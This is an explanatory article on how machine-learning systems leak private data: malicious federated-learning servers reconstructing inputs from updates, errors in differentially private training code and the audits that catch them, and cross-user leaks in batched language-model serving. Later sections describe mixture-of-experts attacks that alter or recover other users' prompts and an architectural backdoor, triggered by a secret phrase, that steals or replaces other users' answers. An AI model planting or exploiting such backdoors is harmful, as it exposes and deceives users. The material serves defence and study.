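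*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) explains how a model update can reveal a layer's input. One unit of a linear layer computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, where the *x* values are its input and *b* is an adjustable constant. If *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to *y*, the slope with respect to *w*₁ is *g* × *x*₁, and the slope with respect to *b* is *g*. The update contains both, so dividing the first by the second gives *x*₁.

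Suppose a bank computes an update from a single payment of 250 euros made at 3 a.m., and *g* is 0.02. The slopes for the two weights are 5 and 0.06, and the slope for *b* is 0.02. The server divides the first two slopes by the third and recovers the amount, 250, and the hour, 3.

A batch normally hides the individual payments because their slopes add up, so the division yields only a mixture. Fowl and colleagues designed a layer that separates the mixture. For images, all the layer's units measure the same quantity, such as average brightness, but each responds only above its own threshold. If one unit responds above 0.5 and the next above 0.6, the difference between their slopes comes from images with a brightness between 0.5 and 0.6. If the batch contains only one such image, the division returns an exact copy of it.

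The researchers placed 128 of these units in front of a standard image model and recovered almost perfect copies of most images in a batch of 64. A smaller version, which added about 1% to the model's size, extracted a single photograph of a minibus with a readable number plate from an update averaged over 16,384 images. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of many participants' updates. The server can still recover images, but it no longer knows whose they are.

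Inspecting the architecture can reveal the problem in some models but not others. An image model usually begins with convolutional layers, which examine small patches of the picture, so a linear layer in front of them would look odd to a reviewer. A malicious server could make the layer less conspicuous by placing it deeper in the model. Models for text or tables often already contain suitable linear layers. The banks' detector works on tables of payments, so the server might need to change only the numbers in an existing layer, and a reviewer checking the architecture would find nothing wrong. The layer can also train normally for many rounds before the server sends the altered numbers.

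In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) consider added layers a weak attack. When a participant loads weights from the server, PyTorch and TensorFlow compare them with the participant's own copy of the architecture. If the server has added a layer, the software reports an error or ignores the extra weights. This check protects a bank that builds the model from its own reviewed code, but it doesn't help if the server also supplies the model code, because the code and weights then match.

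Newer attacks mostly leave the model's architecture unchanged. *ARES* (2026) assumes that participants would reject or detect an unexpected change of architecture, so its server alters only weights and biases, the constants written *b* above. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) and *No More Guessing* (2026) work under similar restrictions and assume that participants use whatever values they receive. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), the server mainly adjusts the biases of the first layer. A reviewer who approved the architecture before training would not see any of these changes.

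Wang and Li still doubt that such attacks are a serious threat in practice. Crude changes leave patterns in the model's weights, such as filters that pass an image through unaltered. A subtler attack called SEER trains the malicious weights, so they show no obvious pattern, and it can extract one image from a batch of 512. But it relies on batch normalisation, which mixes information between the examples in a batch and which many modern models no longer use. Participants also commonly take many training steps before they reply, which tends to overwrite the server's changes to the weights.

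That last argument has limits. *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes* (Nandi, Batista and colleagues, 2025) describes LoKI, an attack built for participants who take several steps, which recovered 76–86% of the training data in a single round. Wang and Li respond that LoKI needs changes to the architecture and weights that a participant could detect. But someone has to check for those changes every round, since the server can send different weights each time.

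Software can detect such code more easily than a person can. Wang and Li's check runs five trial training steps on 128 of the participant's own examples and tests for abnormal changes in the layers that attackers tend to use. It took less than a second on a computer with a powerful graphics card, but would take longer on a phone. Nandi and colleagues look for layers that contribute little to the model's output but learn a great deal from the data. Their method caught 91% of malicious cases and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones.

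Participants can also add random noise to their updates before sending them, whether or not they suspect the server. Fowl and colleagues found that private images remained visible under a small amount of noise, even when it distorted their scale.

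## Why do errors in differentially private training survive code review?

Random noise protects training data only if there is enough of it. Differential privacy lets developers calculate how much is enough and prove it. But the proof covers an algorithm on paper, and researchers have repeatedly found programs that leaked more information than their developers claimed. The programs ran without errors, and some of the models they trained were unusually accurate.

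### What differential privacy promises

Suppose the bank trains its fraud detector on all its payments, and then again with one payment left out. Training involves random choices, so either data set could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the chances of getting any particular model to be nearly the same in both cases. Someone who examines the finished detector then cannot tell with confidence whether the bank used that payment.

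Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.21, no result can be more than 1.23 times as likely with the record as without it. With ε = 8, the ratio can reach almost 3,000. The δ term is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, commonly 0.00001.

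Differential privacy protects one record at a time. A customer with 500 payments gets much weaker protection for her payments as a whole, unless the code treats them as a single record.

### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes how the optimiser obtains the gradient, the list of slopes that contains one number for each weight. Each training step goes as follows:

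1. The program picks a batch of examples at random.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
3. It clips each gradient: if the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a setting.
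5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
6. It accounts for the privacy spent. Every step reveals a little about the data, and a program known as a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from σ, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

The sensitivity of a result is the most that one record can change it, and the noise must be proportional to that sensitivity. Suppose the batch size is 100 and C is 1. Adding one payment changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, and therefore the average by at most 0.01. With σ = 1, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 0.01.

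Suppose the programmer averages the 100 gradients first and clips only the average. One odd payment might have a gradient of length 10,000, which contributes 100 to the average and can outweigh all the other payments. Adding that payment might change the clipped average from −1 to +1 in some direction, a change of 2. The noise is still scaled to a change of 0.01, so it is 200 times too small.

Training runs normally when the code clips the batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The loss falls, and the privacy accountant reports the same ε because its inputs don't include where the clipping happens. The reviewer sees a line that clips and a line that adds noise, both with the right constants. The clipping line also looks familiar, because clipping the average gradient is a common way to stabilize ordinary training. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know that differentially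 private training requires clipping each example's gradient before averaging.

### An audit that found a bug

A privacy audit experimentally measures how much a training procedure leaks and compares this with what its developers promise. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the open-source code for the Backpropagation Clipping method. Its developers had used it to train a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and claimed an ε of 0.21 with a δ of 0.00001, which beat the best earlier result by a factor of 30.

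The auditors started with the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made a second data set by adding one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in its corner, and trained 100,000 models on each data set. An attacker who receives one of these models must guess whether its training data included the extra image. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they have trained on, so the attacker guesses "yes" if the loss on that image is below 2.64. The auditors chose this threshold using separate models, which they then discarded.

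The guess was "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image (true positives) and for 174 of those trained without it (false positives). Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can do:

(true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate ≤ e^ε

To allow for chance, Tramèr and colleagues used conservative counts of 4,491 true positives and 274 false positives. The ratio of true to false positives is then about 16.4, so ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 16.4, or about 2.8. If the claimed ε of 0.21 had been correct, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.23. The auditors trained far more models than they needed. Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one graphics card, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

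The noise was 4,096 times too small because the programmers made a mistake about averaging. The code used a standard loss function, which averages the loss over the batch and so divides each example's contribution to the gradient by the batch size of 4,096. The code clipped the contributions after this division, but the programmers still divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which would have been right if the clipping had come before the averaging.

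A reviewer who checked the noise calculation would have found the usual formula for the sensitivity of an average. A division inside the loss function makes that formula wrong. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier projects with very similar mistakes, and they suggest testing the length of the gradient. If one example can change the gradient by at most *s*, a batch of *B* examples cannot have a gradient longer than *B* × *s*. This test takes only a line or two to write, and the original code failed it.

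Correcting the noise made the model considerably less accurate. Ordinary tests therefore mislead reviewers, because code that adds too little noise scores better than correct code. Reviewers have reason to recheck the noise calculation when a differentially private model is far more accurate than its competitors.

### Planted errors and weak audits

An audit can also miss errors. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues planted three errors in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27 and compared their own audit with older ones.

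One of the errors was clipping after averaging, as in the bank example. Every audit detected it, but the older ones put ε below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The new audit showed that ε was above 35.

In another version, the random number generator had only 100 possible seeds, so it could produce only 100 sets of noise. Two of the older audits missed this. A similar mistake once appeared in the official example of private training for Google's JAX framework, which reused a seed when adding noise to different groups of weights.

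The researchers introduced the remaining error by making the noise slightly too small. Their audit detected it once the real ε had risen to about 1.6, while older audits did not detect it even at 2.17. Errors of this kind can arise when several machines share the work and each adds noise to its own average before the program combines the averages.

The new audit is stronger because it uses knowledge of the algorithm. The auditor inserts an artificial gradient and watches each update. Because the noise is normally distributed, the auditor can estimate its average and spread from common outcomes, then calculate the probability of the rare, revealing ones. Older audits relied on observing those rare outcomes. However, Nasr and colleagues audited single training steps in these tests, and they warn that the method would probably miss an error in how the code selects batches.

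Newer methods need only one training run, because the auditor inserts many artificial examples at once. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their own method and two earlier ones on code with a claimed ε of 8. An audit detects an error in this code only if its estimate of ε is above 8.

| Error in the code | Real ε | Estimate, 2023 method | Estimate, 2025 method | Estimate, 2026 method |
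|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise scaled to half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Batches twice as large a share of the data as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The 2023 method would have passed all three faulty programs, and the 2025 method would have passed one of them. A programmer can double the number of steps by changing one number in a configuration file. A reviewer who sees only that line has no reason to object unless they know the noise was calculated for the old number.

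### Thirteen violations in 12 libraries

Many developers use a library instead of writing these calculations themselves, but libraries have errors too. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024) examined six popular implementations of PATE-GAN, a method for generating artificial data privately, and found privacy violations in all six.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source libraries in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* and reported 13 privacy violations. The functions that add noise were mostly sound. Two members of the team, Erb and Fitzsimons, explain in *Research post* that the errors tend to be in the code that connects these functions, prepares the data, declares the sensitivity and tracks how much of the privacy budget has been used.

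| Library | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Cleans the data, then calculates with the uncleaned copy | One extreme value can exceed the declared sensitivity by any amount |
| Diffprivlib | Uses a variable's lower limit where it needs the larger of the two limits | Too little noise, or none |
| Synthcity | Uses a noise formula that can give zero | Releases the true value |
| Private-PGM | Declares too low a sensitivity | Too little noise |
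| MOSTLY AI | Runs two private calculations but counts the cost of one | The real ε can be twice the reported one |
| dpmm | Reads the range of possible values from the private data | The range can reveal that an unusual record exists |

Some of these errors are visible within a few lines. In SmartNoise, the programmer stored the cleaned data as `newdata` but then used `data` in the calculation. In Diffprivlib, the same limit appears twice, probably because someone copied a line and forgot to change it. If the bank's payments range from 0 to 10,000 euros, the code squares 0 instead of 10,000 and calculates that the term needs no noise. In Private-PGM, the original research code had the correct sensitivity, and the error apparently arose when someone moved the code to the library. A reviewer comparing the two versions could have noticed the difference.

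Catching other errors requires knowing how the privacy proof defines neighbouring data sets. Opacus, Meta's library for private training in PyTorch, calculates the expected batch size from the number of records. That number is public if neighbouring data sets differ by a *replaced* record. But the proof Opacus relies on lets them differ by an *added or removed* record, so the exact number is private and the calculation leaks it. The definition may not appear anywhere near the code. The leak matters mostly for small data sets, and it was still there more than two years after a user reported it.

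Missing or impossible values also cause errors. Programs represent an undefined number as NaN, and testing whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false. Code that clips only values above the limit therefore lets NaN through. Of the libraries tested with such input, only Google's handled it correctly throughout.

The total of 13 is only a rough count of privacy leaks. One of the errors described, in SmartNoise SQL, made the accounting too cautious and leaked nothing. The team also stopped at the first error in each implementation, so there may be more. Four of the 12 libraries had no findings.

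Erb and Fitzsimons conclude that manual review does not reliably catch such errors. This is a judgement, since their study did not measure how often reviewers notice them, but it fits the record of reviewers missing flaws that required an understanding of distant code. Experts can find privacy errors by reading if they study the mathematics closely enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on audits, recounts how manual analysis showed that most versions of one well-known private algorithm, including several from published papers, were not private at all.

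### A privacy check that runs as an ordinary test

Cebere and colleagues found the errors with a method they describe as grey-box, because the auditor sees the code around the noise functions but need not look inside them. It runs the program twice:

1. In the first run, on data set D, the tool records every call to a noise function: the input, the declared sensitivity, the state of the random number generator and the output.
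2. In the second run, the program receives D′, which differs from D in one record. When it calls a noise function, the tool supplies the output from the first run instead of new noise.
3. The tool compares the two runs. The inputs to each noise function may differ by no more than the declared sensitivity, and the settings and the order of the calls must be identical.

Reusing the old outputs matters because later calculations often depend on earlier noisy results. If those results differed between the runs, the later calculations would differ too, even in correct code. With the outputs fixed, any difference outside the noise functions' inputs means private data has influenced something it should not have.

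In one example, a program counts the records and multiplies the count by 2. With three records, the input to the noise function is 6, and with four it is 8. The programmer declared a sensitivity of 1, but the inputs differ by 2, so the tool reports an error at that call. The same check would expose the bank's clipping error if one of the test data sets contained a payment with a very large gradient.

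The tool works with pytest, a common program for testing Python code. Developers mark each noise function once and write a short test with two small data sets. The test can run automatically whenever someone submits a change, alongside the other tests the reviewer sees. The team checked all the libraries in only a few days, and the maintainers of several have agreed to adopt the tests. If developers do not trust a noise function, the tool can run it by itself many times to estimate how much it leaks, which takes much less computation than training thousands of models.

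### When the proof describes different code

In some programs, every line does what its author intended, but the privacy proof applies to a different procedure. The most common mismatch is in how the program chooses its batches.

The standard analysis of DP-SGD uses Poisson sampling, in which the program includes each record in each batch independently with a fixed probability *q*. If the bank has 10,000 payments and *q* is 0.01, the batches contain 100 payments on average, but their size varies. Over 100 steps, any one payment has a 37% chance of never being used. An attacker cannot know whether or when the program used it, and this uncertainty allows the bank to add less noise.

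Most training code instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches of equal size. Each payment then appears exactly once in every pass, which removes some of the uncertainty. Developers prefer shuffling because Poisson sampling needs quick access to every record and chips work most efficiently with batches of equal size. The privacy of shuffled training is much harder to calculate, so many developers shuffle the data but report the ε for Poisson sampling.

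In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues compared the claimed and measured ε for 101 combinations of settings from two published projects and found a substantial gap in about two-thirds of them. In the worst case, a language model had a claimed ε of 3 and a measured ε of 12.7. For one image model, the gap was negligible, at 6.24 against 6.39.

These figures come from a simplified procedure with data chosen to help the attacker, not from the published models. When the researchers trained small neural networks with batches of 100, they still measured an ε of about 3.5 where the Poisson figure was 1. With batches of 1,000, they found only small gaps, and only in some settings. When the attacker controlled the gradient of only one record, the measured ε never exceeded the claimed value. The extra leakage may therefore often be modest in practice. But differential privacy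 is a worst-case guarantee, and the stated ε was wrong for many of these settings.

Shuffling is easy to see in the code. One of the two projects mentioned it, and Annamalai and colleagues found it in the other by reading the data-loading code. A reviewer can do the same, but must also compare the loader with the assumptions of the privacy accountant, which is usually in another file or library.

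A related mistake is easier to catch automatically. Some programs divide the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. A text search of public code on GitHub found this order in about 290 files, or 2.6% of those that did both steps. Most of that code probably had nothing to do with private training. Where the claimed ε was 0.1, this order raised the measured ε from 0.09 to 1.00. A static-analysis rule could flag it, since the search used only a simple pattern.

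Researchers still disagree about another gap, the division by the batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof covers the noisy sum, but the program then divides that sum. If the divisor depends on the number of records, so does the final amount of noise. With five records instead of four, the noise is 20% smaller, and an attacker who sees a million noisy numbers can easily measure the difference.

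Their experiments confirmed extra leakage in four published methods, but only with data sets of a few records. Cebere's earlier tests had found the accounting in Opacus accurate for large data sets. Wang and colleagues calculate that the gap can remain noticeable even with 60,000 examples, but their audit was too slow to test this.

They also found from the Opacus code that the rule for dividing had changed between versions. Three of the four published methods used a version whose rule differed from the one in the method's own paper. At the bank, the engineer could introduce such a change by editing a library's version number.

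### What passing an audit does not prove

An audit gives a lower bound on the leakage. If this bound is above the claimed ε, the claim is almost certainly false. If it is below, the code may be correct or the attack may have been too weak. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, the 2023 method estimated an ε of 5.5 for a program whose real ε was 22.

The result also depends on the record the auditor adds. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 images before choosing the one that revealed the most. Even if that image had revealed nothing, the developers' claim would still have been unproven, because differential privacy has to hold for every possible record.

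Record and replay has a similar weakness because it tests only the parts of the program that run with the chosen data sets. It would miss an error that appears only when a category is empty, for example. Developers must also mark by hand some of the values that should not depend on private data, and they may forget one. The tool must control the random numbers, so it cannot test programs that take them from special hardware.

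Some researchers have tried to avoid testing by writing private programs in special languages that let a computer check the privacy proof. According to the survey by Annamalai and colleagues, these languages work well for simple algorithms but poorly for DP-SGD, and they rely on the basic noise functions being correct.

According to the survey, a good audit should also take only one or two training runs, leave the code unmodified and give an estimate close to the real ε. By early 2025 researchers had achieved all of this for simple noise functions but not for DP-SGD. The 2026 method by Agrawal and colleagues needs one run, and its estimate reached 84% of the real ε on correct code, but the auditor has to insert artificial gradients and observe every step. Estimates are much lower when the auditor sees only the finished model. Under that restriction, Nasr and colleagues could show an ε of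 only about 1.6 for an image model with a theoretical limit of 8, so a program could leak far more than its developers claim and still pass the audit.

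## Can a model's design leak one user's data to another?

A model also handles private data after training, when people send it questions, documents or payment records. Services usually process several users' requests together. If the model's design lets these requests affect one another, one user may learn what another submitted, even if the weights contain no private data.

### Why requests share a batch

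A chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Once it has fetched them, it can apply them to several requests almost as quickly as to one. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), adding an eleventh request to a batch raised total output by about 10%, to 931 tokens (words or word fragments) per second, so it slowed the other requests very little.

The service stacks the waiting requests in one array, runs the model once and gives each user their own row of the result. Suppose the bank offers its fraud detector to client firms, and a batch contains one payment from firm A and one from firm B. Isolation requires that firm B's result depend only on firm B's payment. Security researchers call this property non-interference.

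Most operations in a neural network process each row of a batch separately, which keeps users' data isolated. An operation that works across rows, such as an average, a maximum or a ranking, can break that isolation. Reviewers are used to seeing such operations because training code needs them, for instance to average the loss over a batch.

A fair test of isolation keeps the batch the same size and replaces only the other users' data. Comparing a request's result alone with its result in a batch also changes the batch size, which can alter the answer even if no other user's text has influenced it. Chips round their sums, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size changes the order in which they add. *CoRun* (2026) defines a stricter property, batch invariance, under which a request's output stays the same whatever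 the size and contents of the batch. According to *LLM-42*, the usual way to achieve this is slow, which may be why developers use it mostly for debugging and verification.

### Experts with limited room

Some language models break isolation between users because of a design meant to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The open model Mixtral has 46.7 billion weights but uses about 12.9 billion for any one token.

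If too many tokens go to one expert, the others sit idle. Developers therefore often limit how many tokens each expert accepts:

capacity = *C* × *k* × (tokens in the batch) ÷ (number of experts)

Here *k* is the number of experts per token, and *C* is a setting that allows for uneven demand. A token that arrives at a full expert either skips it or goes to another one. The limit applies to the whole batch, so one user's tokens can take places that would otherwise go to another user's tokens.

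*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes an attack that changes the answer to someone else's question by filling an expert to its token limit. The question, "1+1=", was in a batch of eight requests totalling 96 tokens. Each of the eight experts in a layer accepted up to 38 tokens. The researchers repeatedly made random changes to the other seven requests and kept those that made the right answer less likely. After about 60 rounds, the seven requests had filled one expert, which then dropped a token from the question, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

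The experiment heavily favored the attacker, who wrote the other seven requests in the batch and always placed the victim's question last, when the experts were fullest. Mixtral's standard code has no capacity limit, so the researchers had to add one. The attack failed without that limit, and also when each expert could accept at least half of the batch.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that a related design can reveal what another user wrote. In expert-choice routing, each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch and takes a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. If an attacker correctly guesses a token in the victim's message, the guess and the real token can tie for an expert's last slot. Their order in the batch then decides which one the expert takes, and this affects the attacker's own output. The attacker can use this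 effect to confirm guesses one token at a time.

Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a common English word spelled out letter by letter. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router, and rounded the router's numbers to make ties more common. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could put the same secret message in repeated batches. The attacker also had to determine which experts each token had passed through. With eight experts per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of possible routes by 256. Yona and colleagues consider the attack currently infeasible against real systems, but they expect that others could make it more efficient.

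Both weaknesses are visible in the code, which first joins all the users' tokens into one long list, often in a single line that reshapes an array, and later assigns places to tokens or ranks them across the whole list. Each step is routine, so a reviewer has to connect them and ask whose tokens are competing. Removing the capacity limit stopped the attack by Hayes and colleagues but wastes computation and memory. Shuffling the batch or raising the limit only makes the attack harder.

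Code that records the router's choices also deserves attention. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends treating such records as sensitive, because someone who obtains them can reconstruct much of the user's prompt. A reviewer might assume that a line logging them is harmless debugging code.

### A leak added on purpose

Someone who can edit a model's computation graph can break the isolation between users in almost any architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase in a request. Earlier backdoors of this kind changed the model's answer to the attacker's own input, but this one affects other users whose requests are in the same batch. Every time the phrase activates the backdoor, the attacker can receive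 the answer meant for another user or replace it with one the attacker chose.

The attacker can also steer the model's answer to another user, for example by making it refuse a harmless request. Steering can also reveal the victim's question if it makes the model repeat it before answering. In tests on three language models, this worked for 88–100% of questions when the researchers altered the best layer. Some other layers worked much less well, but an attacker can test every layer in advance.

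The attacker usually cannot choose who shares the batch, so it is hard to target a particular person. A service with many users would still expose whoever happened to be in the same batch.

In one model with more than 4,000 operations, the backdoors for stealing and replacing answers needed 19 extra operations in total and added 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. As with other backdoors, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss them. Küchler and colleagues consider it practically impossible to find such a small addition by reading the graph, though they did not test this with reviewers.

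A reviewer would have a better chance with the source code, where a layer that occurs dozens of times in the graph may appear only once. Code that copies values from one position in the batch to another would also look strange, since model code normally treats every position alike. But the researchers added their backdoor to a model in the ONNX format, which developers use to move finished models between programs, so a review of the original source code would not have included the altered file.

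Küchler and colleagues think code review and similar procedures at frontier laboratories may deter employees from planting such backdoors. They see a greater risk in redistributed models. Outsiders often convert a model to another format or publish a fine-tuned version on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A company that downloads one of these receives a finished graph, with no list of changes to review. This is the researchers' judgement, and they did not measure how often employees or outsiders plant backdoors.

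### How the Batch Isolation Checker works

To detect such leaks, Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, a static-analysis tool for computation graphs. It uses information-flow analysis to track whose data could have influenced each number in the model. The tool does not need the secret phrase, because it examines where data could go for any input.

The checker gives each user a numbered label. For every number in the graph, it stores the smallest and largest labels of the users whose data may have influenced that number. Firm A's payment starts with the pair (1, 1) and firm B's with (2, 2). The weights belong to no user, so they have the neutral pair (+∞, −∞).

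When an operation combines two numbers, the checker combines their pairs by the following rule:

(*a*₁, *a*₂) ⋆ (*b*₁, *b*₂) = (min(*a*₁, *b*₁), max(*a*₂, *b*₂))

If the model multiplies firm A's amount by a weight, the product has the pair (min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)) = (1, 1), so it still depends only on firm A.

Each kind of operation has its own rule for passing on labels. An operation on a single number keeps its pair. A matrix multiplication combines the pairs of all the numbers that contribute to each result, and an operation that rearranges an array rearranges the pairs in the same way. At the end, the checker compares the pairs on each user's output with the expected ones. It flags the model if firm A's result has anything other than (1, 1), or firm B's anything other than (2, 2). (Results that depend on no user's data are also safe.)

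Suppose the engineer at the bank decides to scale the payments by dividing each amount by the largest one in the batch:

| Step | Firm A | Firm A's pair | Firm B | Firm B's pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the amount | 250 | (1, 1) | 40 | (2, 2) |
| Find the largest amount in the batch | 250 | (1, 2) | 250 | (1, 2) |
| Divide the amount by the largest | 1 | (1, 2) | 0.16 | (1, 2) |

The maximum depends on both payments, so its pair is (min(1, 2), max(1, 2)), or (1, 2). Both scaled amounts inherit this pair, and so does everything the model calculates from them. The checker therefore flags both outputs.

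This design leaks information about firm A's payment to firm B. If firm B could see the scaled amount, it could divide 40 by 0.16 and learn that firm A's payment was 250 euros. The detector returns only a probability of fraud, which makes the calculation harder, but that probability still depends on firm A's payment. Dividing by a fixed 10,000 euros instead would keep the labels separate.

If each row of a NumPy array `x` is one payment, `x.max(axis=0)` finds the largest value of each feature across all the payments, while `x.max(axis=1)` finds the largest value within each payment. Only the first combines data from different users. The two calls differ by one digit, and both run without errors.

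Two labels per number are enough even for large batches. If users 1, 3 and 7 have influenced a number, its pair is (1, 7). The pair omits user 3, but the difference between its labels still shows that users' data may have mixed. Later operations can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so the two labels will stay different.

The checker also marks random numbers, because some operations use a number to choose which row of an array to copy. The checker can work out the row when that number is a constant, but has to assume the model could copy any row when it is random.

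These rules can produce false alarms. If the model adds firm B's amount to firm A's and then subtracts it again, exact arithmetic leaves only firm A's amount, but the pair is still (1, 2). A flagged model therefore needs further investigation. Passing the check proves isolation, as long as the checker's assumptions hold.

### What a check of 1,680 models found

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files, about a terabyte, from a Hugging Face collection of ONNX models. It proved 361 free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269. The other 1,050 got neither result, which could happen if a file was malformed, did not process batches, had array sizes that the researchers could not fix in advance, or used an operation for which the checker had no rule. The most complex models took less than 30 minutes each to check on an ordinary server.

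Of the files with a verdict, 43% leaked. Nobody had planted the leak. In all 269 files, it came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard operation for reducing precision. The 43% rate probably does not apply to models in general, because the researchers selected versions stored at reduced precision.

Quantisation replaces precise numbers with coarser ones that take less memory and are faster to process. This operation converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The definition in ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* sets the distance between neighbouring steps as follows:

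scale = (largest value − smallest value) ÷ 255

The range always includes zero. The largest and smallest values come from the whole array, which in a batch includes every user's data.

Suppose firm A has a value of 0.37 somewhere in the model, and the values in the batch range from 0 to 2.55. The scale is 0.01, so the model stores 0.37 exactly, as 37. If firm B sends a different payment that produces a value of 25.5, the scale becomes 0.1. Firm A's value is now 3.7 steps, which the model rounds to 4 and later converts back to 0.40. Firm A's result may change slightly because of firm B's payment.

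Developers had noticed this effect but treated it as a matter of accuracy. In *Dynamic Quantization produces inconsistent outputs*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, someone replied that the behaviour was expected because the minimum and maximum are taken over all the elements. A reviewer can see the name of the operation or the setting that selects it, but to recognise a privacy problem, they also have to know that the array will contain several users' data when the model is in service.

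### Whether an attacker could use the quantisation leak

Küchler and colleagues thought the leak might be difficult to exploit. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues have since used it to recover text from three small language models, the largest with 135 million weights (*Quantamination*, 2026). The attacker shared a batch with one victim and saw only the probability of the most likely token in the attacker's own output. The attacker tested which candidate token would have had exactly the same effect on that probability, and identified 99.6–100% of the victim's tokens this way.

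These rates exclude attempts that took more than four hours. On encyclopedia text, the two general-purpose models finished 96 and 88 of 100 attempts. A model trained on children's stories finished all 100 attempts on such stories but only 8 on news articles, because it was poor at predicting which words to try first.

The attack also worked on models that recognise handwritten digits, provided the attacker's 10,000 candidate images included a copy of the victim's image. Without that copy, the attacker correctly guessed which digit the image showed only 10–16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

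Real services are noisier, which makes the attack harder because it depends on differences as small as a millionth. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, the probabilities varied from one run to the next. Larger batches add more noise, although an attacker could fill the remaining places in the batch with identical requests. Nobody has shown the attack working against a commercial service, but a company that promises to isolate users' data should not rely on noise to protect it.

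The leak is easy to remove. A program can calculate a separate scale for each token, so that one user's values don't affect another's. Foerster and colleagues note that this can also be faster and more accurate. Alternatively, developers can measure suitable scales in advance. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* describes how its tool stores these scales as constants and uses them for all inputs.

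Many programs use a separate scale for each token with 8-bit integers. But vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, used one scale for the whole batch by default when it converted a model to 8-bit floating-point numbers at launch. ONNX Runtime and PyTorch also had dynamic modes that shared a scale by default. One option in the launch command turns on the vLLM mode, and a reviewer of the model code may never see that option.

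### Leaks the checker cannot see

The checker's proof covers only one set of input sizes. A backdoor could activate only when a batch or a prompt has a certain length, so a service has to check every size it uses. The checker also cannot analyse models whose array sizes depend on the data, or models that build their graph as they run. ONNX's own validation tool cannot replace the checker because it does not test for isolation, and ONNX (2026) provides it only on a best-effort basis.

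The proof also assumes that the compiler and the chip's software carry out the graph faithfully. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that some fast methods of matrix multiplication do not. These methods save work by adding rows together and later subtracting what does not belong. Suppose a program keeps only two significant digits and needs to recover 1.4. If it adds and then subtracts 2.3, it gets 1.4. If it uses 97 instead, the sum of 98.4 is rounded to 98, and subtracting 97 leaves 1, so the added number has changed the result when it should have cancelled out.

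The rows in a batch can belong to different users. Xie and colleagues ran a model with 14 billion weights using FalconGEMM, an existing fast routine, and changed only the text of the other request in the batch. The first user's answer changed for 39.6–43.9% of 164 questions, but it never changed with standard routines. The first user's output also revealed which of 32 candidate texts the other request contained in at least 99.4% of cases.

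The computation graph would show only an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the checker would find nothing wrong. Accuracy tests might not reveal the problem either. On one set of questions, the model scored 32–33% with FalconGEMM and 35% without it. Xie and colleagues built a version that does the additions and subtractions on whole numbers small enough to need no rounding, so the unwanted terms cancel exactly. This version was still slightly faster than the serving program's standard 8-bit method.

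Other leaks occur in the software that stores and returns users' data. In 2023 a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports that llama-server, a program for running language models, did not tie a saved session to the client that created it, so another client with a valid key could ask the server to restore it.

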